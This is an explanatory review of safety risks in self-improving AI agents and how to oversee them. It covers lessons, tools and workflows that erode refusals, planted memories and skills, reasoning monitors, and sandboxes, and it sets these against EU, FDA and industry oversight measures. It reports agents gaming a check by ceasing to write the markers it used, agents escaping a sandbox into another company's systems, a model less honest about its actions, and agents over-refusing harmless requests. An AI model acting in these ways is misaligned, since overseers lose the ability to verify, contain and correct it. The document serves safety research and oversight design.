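In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Absolute Zero) add the missing control for prompt length. They used ReasoningBank and a similar method to collect lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then tested the agents on harmful requests. In one condition, they replaced the lessons with extra descriptive instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

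| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Padding of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding had almost no effect, so length can't explain the change. The pattern was similar on household tasks, but the increases were smaller. The control doesn't show that the lessons had to come from the agent's own experience. Any text with instructions for completing tasks might have the same effect, and the researchers didn't test a human-written guide of equal length.

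Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety behavior to lessons that describe how to proceed but rarely when to stop. For example, a household robot's harmless lesson about lighting a stove for dinner becomes dangerous if someone wants to start a fire. Even a routine pattern such as "open, then place" can push the agent toward acting. Retrieving more lessons at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each lesson was harmless on its own.

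Zhao and colleagues found that some responses changed from safe to unsafe mainly because the lessons helped the agent produce output in the correct format, not because it became less cautious. In these cases, the original agent had tried to carry out the request and failed. They made up 0% to 17% of the changes in the browser tests, depending on the model, and 18% to 39% in the household tests. The remaining cases still show a substantial change in what the agents were willing to do.

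In the household tests, unsafe behavior rose sharply over the first updates and then leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

### Insecure tools and workflows

A tool that an agent writes for one task can become dangerous when the agent reuses it for another. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive, which gave the agent a reason to write an unpacking tool. The second involved an archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite files outside the chosen folder.

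GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models, was unsafe in 76% of runs. This figure is often quoted, but the average across the models was 65.5%. In about half of the unsafe runs, the stored tool was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was secure but the agent used it without necessary checks. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

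This experiment shows that agents store insecure code and use it again, so one mistake can affect many later tasks. It doesn't show that self-improvement made the agents less secure, because it didn't compare them with agents that write new code for the second task, and that code might be just as vulnerable. The instructions also promised a reward for creating helpful tools.

For the workflow pathway, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for a better sequence of model calls. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and revised the sequence over 20 rounds, using its scores on short coding problems. The best version wrote three independent solutions and had the model choose one. Accuracy on these problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

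No step in the new workflow looks unsafe, but choosing among several answers can remove refusals. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the final step always prefers code to a refusal, the whole workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step tended to select more detailed answers. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message saying so.

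### Results with newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Das and colleagues tested three newer ones (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna) as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records.

In each of 48 sequences, the assistant does five ordinary tasks and can update its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switch off updates and give both this assistant and a paired one that never updated itself the same five tasks, which can be completed safely. For example, the first assistant might learn to combine calendar, email and insurance records when preparing for a medical appointment. That habit becomes a problem when it later answers a request from the user's employer.

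The updated assistants behaved unsafely in 43.9% of 720 tests and the paired assistants in none, but the tests were selected to produce this contrast. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times to find a version in which only the updated assistant failed.

Counting every version that the search tried gives a fairer comparison. The updated assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the paired assistants failed in 833 (24.3%). Only the updated assistant failed on 514 task versions, and only the paired one failed on 242. Self-improvement may have prevented some of those 242 failures, although the same agent can also behave differently from one run to the next. The 8-point gap still probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the search targeted failures by updated assistants. Many of the tasks are also rewrites of one another, so they provide less evidence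 than 3,435 separate tasks would.

In the selected tests, assistants with updated tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for those with updated instructions and 37.1% for those with updated memory procedures. One assistant had written a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. Failures with updated instructions often came from rules with words like "always" or "all future" that overrode an earlier safety rule.

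Kimi K2.5 failed most often, at 60.8%, compared with 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Kimi K2.5 also rewrote the tasks and judged all the results, so the ranking needs to be confirmed with another judge. These results extend the finding to newer models, but they don't show how often a deployed assistant would become unsafe.

### How much the mitigations recover

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each pathway except the agent's own insecure tools. For weights, they trained the model to prefer the safer answer in each of 1,000 pairs. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and make its own decision. For the workflow, they gave the final step an instruction to avoid unsafe answers. The last column shows how much of the lost safety each remedy restored.

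| Measure | Before self-improvement | After | With the remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory: refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The result for weights looks best, but the improvement is only 13 answers out of 400 and could be largely chance. The memory instruction did not measurably reduce coding performance, since the agent still solved 60% of its software issues. But the agent refused only two thirds of requests for malicious code, which is still far from refusing nearly all of them. The workflow remedy depends on a person noticing which step causes the problem.

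Shao and colleagues propose scanning the code of tools that an agent writes itself before the agent stores them, then having a model check whether a tool is safe for each new use. They didn't test this proposal. The check before each reuse matters because a tool that is safe for customer records can be unsafe for medical ones.

Another option is to store examples of refusals along with examples of completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. Examples of refusing largely prevented the rise in unsafe behavior, even when the memory also contained examples of carrying out harmful requests. But the agents then refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. The stored examples seem to have shifted the agents' general tendency to act or refuse without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

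Das and colleagues instead tried to catch unsafe answers by monitoring the model's written reasoning. Trained classifiers flag suspicious reasoning, such as a plan to include private details, and GPT-5.6 Sol then checks whether the model corrected the problem. In a test on Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

The monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs after updates to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% after updates to tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the model's reasoning can look harmless because it doesn't mention what the tool will do, perhaps because the model has no information about it. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, which some companies hide. Das and colleagues couldn't include Grok 4.3 because its reasoning was encrypted.

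### Planted memories and tools

An attacker can exploit the same persistence. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. If the agent keeps nothing between tasks, the instructions disappear from its input when the task ends. A self-improving agent may save them as a lesson. When the agent retrieves the lesson weeks later, the lesson appears among the agent's own notes, and the web page may no longer exist.

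A planted skill can be worse than a planted note because its code may run every time the agent uses the skill. If the agent also trains on its experience, deleting the file may not remove what the model has learned from it. Das and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers poisoned an agent's memory just by interacting with the agent normally. A single bad memory may be enough, since one well-rated refund was followed by a lasting change in the simulated customer service agent.

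Shao and colleagues tested whether models reject malicious code when building tools. They hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into reusable tools. Qwen3-235B had the highest refusal rate, at 7.28%, and GPT-4o refused only one sample.

The test made the malicious code hard to detect. The code came from an existing dataset, but a model had disguised it within each project so that other models would not notice it. The instructions also told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. An agent that follows those instructions will miss most hidden code, so the prompt partly explains the low refusal rates.

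The defense was an instruction to assess each project's safety and refuse to package unsafe ones. Refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently find much of the malicious code when told to look for it. Shao and colleagues don't report how many clean projects the same instruction would make an agent reject.

Qwen3-235B still accepted about 115 of the 371 malicious samples. An agent with the same 69% detection rate would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.69³) of accepting at least one of three malicious projects, assuming its chances of catching each were independent. The test ended when the agent accepted or refused a project, so it doesn't measure how long an accepted tool would stay in use or how much damage it would do. Malicious code can remain inactive until a particular input triggers it, so a tool that passes its first tests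 may still be dangerous months later.

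## Overseeing an agent that keeps changing

A safety evaluation describes the version of an agent that the evaluators tested. If the agent keeps learning, the version in use may have different notes, tools or weights by the time the results arrive.

Suppose a shop's customer service agent accepts 20 changes to itself each day, and a full safety evaluation takes three days. By the time an evaluation started on Monday morning ends on Thursday, the agent has changed 60 more times. If the shop starts a new evaluation after every change, about 60 evaluations are running at any time, and the changes they cover are already in use. If it can run only one evaluation at a time, the agent in use is between 60 and 120 changes ahead of the last version with a result. If one accepted change in 200 makes the agent seriously less safe, there is about a 26% chance that 60 changes include at least one that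 does, and about a 45% chance that 120 changes do.

The shop could close the gap by collecting 60 changes, evaluating them as one batch and releasing them only if the batch passes. Customers would then always deal with an evaluated version, but a lesson would take three to six days to reach them. If a batch failed because of one bad change, finding it by repeatedly halving the batch would take about six more evaluations, or 18 days. Testing all 60 changes separately but at once would take three days and cost 60 times as much as one evaluation, and it could still miss harm that arises only when two changes combine.

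Research systems already change at a similar pace. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or nearly six a day. Products can make the problem worse, because an agent that keeps a separate memory for each customer soon has as many versions as customers.

Even a change that people make deliberately can invalidate an earlier approval. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explains that the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, because it was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found this because it tested the new version separately.

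### Frozen parts and sandboxes

The most direct control is to keep the agent from editing some parts of the system. In both the DGM and Hyperagents, which lets an agent edit its own improver, people set the scoring and the agents couldn't change it. In the main experiments, the same was true of the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

Freezing the selection rule doesn't seem to have hurt performance much. In a side experiment with Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the agents rewrite the rule. The average final score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the fixed, human-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that letting agents edit the rule brought no clear benefit.

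A frozen evaluator is still vulnerable if it relies on records that the agent can change. One DGM agent, for example, disabled a check by no longer writing the markers that the check used. Software outside the agent should therefore write the logs. OpenAI has proposed keeping records of agent activity in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. People must also be able to update the frozen parts, because agents can learn to exploit a test that never changes.

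A sandbox limits what an agent can reach while it runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and never used its agents for real software development. Hyperagents had similar limits and no general access to outside networks. These restrictions suit an experiment, but a customer service agent can't do its job without access to customers and their orders.

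Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these measures have caused significant costs and delays to research, and that many workloads were still paused in August until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

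### Logs, rollback and monitoring

The DGM's archive lets researchers trace when a feature appeared and return to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues logged and published all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes and test results for Hyperagents.

Rollback restores the agent but doesn't reverse what it did. The shop can delete a bad lesson about refunds, but it may not get the money back. The shop also has to restore the code, prompt and memory together, since an old tool may not work with new notes. If the bad change was number 20 of 60, returning to version 19 also discards the 40 later changes, some of them useful. Removing only the bad change keeps the later ones, but some of those notes may repeat the same mistake in other words.

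Monitoring has an advantage over evaluation here, because a monitor checks whichever version is in use. At OpenAI, classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. An agent can still do a lot in an hour, and a monitor developed on one version may be less accurate on later ones.

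### Safety tests for every change

A loop can add a short safety test to its acceptance test. Suppose the approved version of the shop's agent carries out 1% of harmful requests, and a bad change raises this to 5%. The loop gives every new version 100 harmful requests and rejects any version that carries out four or more. This would catch the bad change about 74% of the time and reject about 2% of harmless changes. With 20 changes a day, the test would take 2,000 runs a day and reject a harmless change about once every three days.

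Each new version of the agent should be compared with the approved version, not the previous one. If each change makes the agent carry out another 0.2% of harmful requests, the share it carries out rises by 12 percentage points over 60 changes. Reliably detecting one 0.2-point increase would take more than 30,000 test requests for each version. Detecting the accumulated increase takes only 100, provided the shop has kept its original standard.

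Using a test to decide which changes to keep can also select for agents that pass it without being safer. The shop therefore needs separate safety tests outside the loop, and these are likely to be the slow ones that caused the delay.

### Staged release and human approval

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, that version gets 100 requests on its first day. A fault that appears once in 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of not appearing that day. The shop would need about 3,000 requests, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it. By then the agent would have proposed another 600 changes. The shop must also stop the trial version from learning during those 30 days, or the agent at the end of the trial will differ from the one at the start.

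Human approval is limited by reviewers' time. At 15 minutes per change, 20 changes a day take five hours to review. The usual compromise is to approve small changes automatically and send large ones to a person, but the number of edited lines is a poor measure of risk. The DGM agent disabled its check with a short edit to one file, and a comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a structured format. A hurried reviewer could easily have approved it. Sorting changes by what they affect makes more sense. The shop could accept a note about delivery times automatically, have an engineer review new tools and standing instructions, and require two people to approve anything that affects permissions, logging or tests.

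Reviewers may also get worse at the job. *Agentic Evolution*, a review by Microsoft's Sico Team, describes human input to self-improving systems as rare and low-bandwidth. It also examines nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labor economics, and finds that ordinary use of AI without added structure can weaken people's ability to judge work independently, often without their noticing. The effect isn't inevitable, since it depends on the task and how people use the system. But a reviewer who approves hundreds of sensible edits with an AI assistant's help may be less prepared to catch a bad one.

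The DGM had no approval step. Zhang and colleagues monitored performance and code changes, but the system evaluated each modification without human intervention.

### Which changes people can read

How much a reviewer can learn from looking at a change depends on where the agent stored it.

| What changed | What a reviewer can inspect | How to undo one change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | the note, and the attempt it came from if the log survives | delete the note and any others based on it |
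| Prompt or skill file | the exact words added or removed | restore the old words |
| Tools and harness code | the edit, and what the code does when it runs | reverse the edit, unless later code depends on it |
| Model weights | the training data and the model's behavior in tests | restore an earlier copy, which also removes later training |

The notes that agents saved in the Hyperagents experiments show how useful readable changes can be. One agent noted that its new instructions for reviewing papers would make it reject borderline papers by default. A conference organizer who read that note could object before the agent reviewed anything. If training had produced the same preference in the weights, the organizer might have noticed only a lower acceptance rate.

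The agent's explanation for a change may be wrong, though. In another Hyperagents record, the agent says that words such as "fair" and "recognize" in an earlier prompt made the reviewer too lenient. That is plausible, but it is the agent's guess about why a score fell. Readable text can also have effects that no one reading it would predict. In the misevolution experiments, harmless lessons about completing tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests.

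Weight updates are harder to review because what the model learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers. Reading the training data helps only partly. Shao and colleagues found nothing unsafe in the puzzles from one Absolute Zero run, although the training had made the model less safe. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity represents, may eventually make weight changes easier to inspect. OpenAI's activity classifiers are a limited step in that direction. They can flag a suspicious state but don't explain what the model has learned.

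A company that wants reviewable changes therefore has a reason to keep lessons outside the model, even when training would work better. It also has to keep those lessons short enough to read. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code so complex that people no longer understand it.

### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act accounts for systems that learn after release, but its main rules on this apply only to high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants, but not an ordinary coding agent. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself.

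Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn, it also says that changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

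Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply on December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

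A hiring agent that writes its own memory might save this note after a few months: "Applicants with a gap in employment rarely reach the final round. Rank them lower." If the provider documents only that the agent saves lessons from past decisions, the provider has predetermined how the agent learns but not what it learns. That description seems too general, because the Act requires a detailed description of planned changes and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

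A provider could limit the agent to notes about document formats and office procedures, and have separate software reject any note about applicants' characteristics. The note about employment gaps would then clearly fall outside the plan. It would be a substantial modification if it also affected compliance, for example by making the agent less accurate or more biased. Someone would still have to notice the note, because nothing prompts the agent to report that it has triggered a legal duty.

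The feedback rule in Article 15(4) fits this case better. If the agent ranks people with employment gaps lower, fewer of them will reach the final round, and the agent's records will seem to confirm the note. The rule would require the provider to take measures against this loop even if the provider had predicted it in the documentation.

The Act is less clear about small changes that add up. Sixty notes might each be too minor to affect compliance, yet together make the agent substantially different. A provider that checks each note only against the previous version would miss the combined change, for the same reason as the shop's safety test.

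### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews the plan for a device's future changes before the device goes on sale. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make to a device, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need its own review. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that people make.

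In effect, the FDA approves the acceptance test in advance, and the manufacturer applies it to each version. This works well for bounded changes. For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans could get permission to adjust the alert threshold for each hospital, within a stated range, if the adjusted version still finds 95% of strokes in a set of local scans.

A free-form memory doesn't fit this scheme. Suppose the software is an agent and saves the note "Doctors on the night shift dismiss most alerts. Hold minor ones until morning." The manufacturer couldn't have listed this change in advance, and a test of how well the agent reads scans wouldn't detect it, because the agent would still recognize the stroke but tell the doctor too late. To stay within its plan, the manufacturer would have to restrict the memory to fields with known effects, such as the threshold,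 or have people turn useful notes into planned updates. Either choice would make the agent's memory much less flexible.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

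*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply during training, while the model is still changing. The guidelines include a monitor that can pause a run automatically, the ability to roll back, a written record of dissent before a run begins, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

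As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They would therefore not apply to a released agent that edits its own prompt or memory.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of a wider process. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. These reviews depend on how widely people will use the model. An agent that rewrites its harness after release doesn't enter a new stage, so going by OpenAI's description, nothing would automatically trigger another review, although the company monitors most external use.

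OpenAI has also proposed common rules for the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of capability. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what would count as passing.

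### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company could follow a model as it changes instead of testing one finished version. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations.

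| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine their developers' controls in training, tests or internal use | six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | access to versions saved during the run, recorded attempts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
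| Goodfire | models' internal activity during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment is the most relevant to version drift because METR can compare versions from different points in the same run. But its scope is narrower than METR had proposed, and it covers only one run.

The pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than "employee level". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the pilot as a first step with credible partners. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects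 that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can interview. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions described in the article come from the assessors' own announcements.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its team is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This lets readers tell whether the team found no problems or lacked the access needed to check for them.

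Better access alone won't solve the problem of having too much to review. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Whether ordinary change control is enough

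Software companies already manage frequent change. Many release new code several times a day, keep every version, run automated tests, try changes on a few users and reverse those that go wrong. Most of what an LLM agent edits is text or code, so the same tools work on it. The company running the agent also controls the pace, so if it can evaluate only 20 changes a week, it doesn't have to accept 20 a day. Continuous assurance is not a new idea either. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes safety assurance as a process that starts with development and ends only when the system goes out of use. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that testing can catch a dangerous regression before it reaches users.

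But ordinary change control relies on engineers knowing roughly what a change will affect. A programmer who edits the export function knows to test exports and the code that depends on them. A note about how to finish software tasks can change whether an agent agrees to write malware, so it is unclear which small set of tests to run. Ordinary testing also relies on software behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. That isn't a safe assumption for models, and OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognize tests.

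Long raises a more basic objection. Safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then define the conditions in which the system should operate. He argues that trying to do this for advanced AI immediately raises hard scientific problems. An agent's memory is one example. A customer's complaint is part of the environment when it arrives, but becomes part of the system once the agent saves a lesson from it. Customers can therefore change the system after the company has assessed it, simply by writing to the agent.

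How much this matters depends on what the agent can do between evaluations. If payment software outside the agent's control limits refunds to $50 each and 20 a day, a bad lesson about refunds can cost the shop at most $3,000 in the three days an evaluation takes. Ordinary change control is probably enough for that risk, because the limit holds whatever the agent learns. The case for it is much weaker if the agent can find a way past such limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or if no one can reverse the agent's mistakes.
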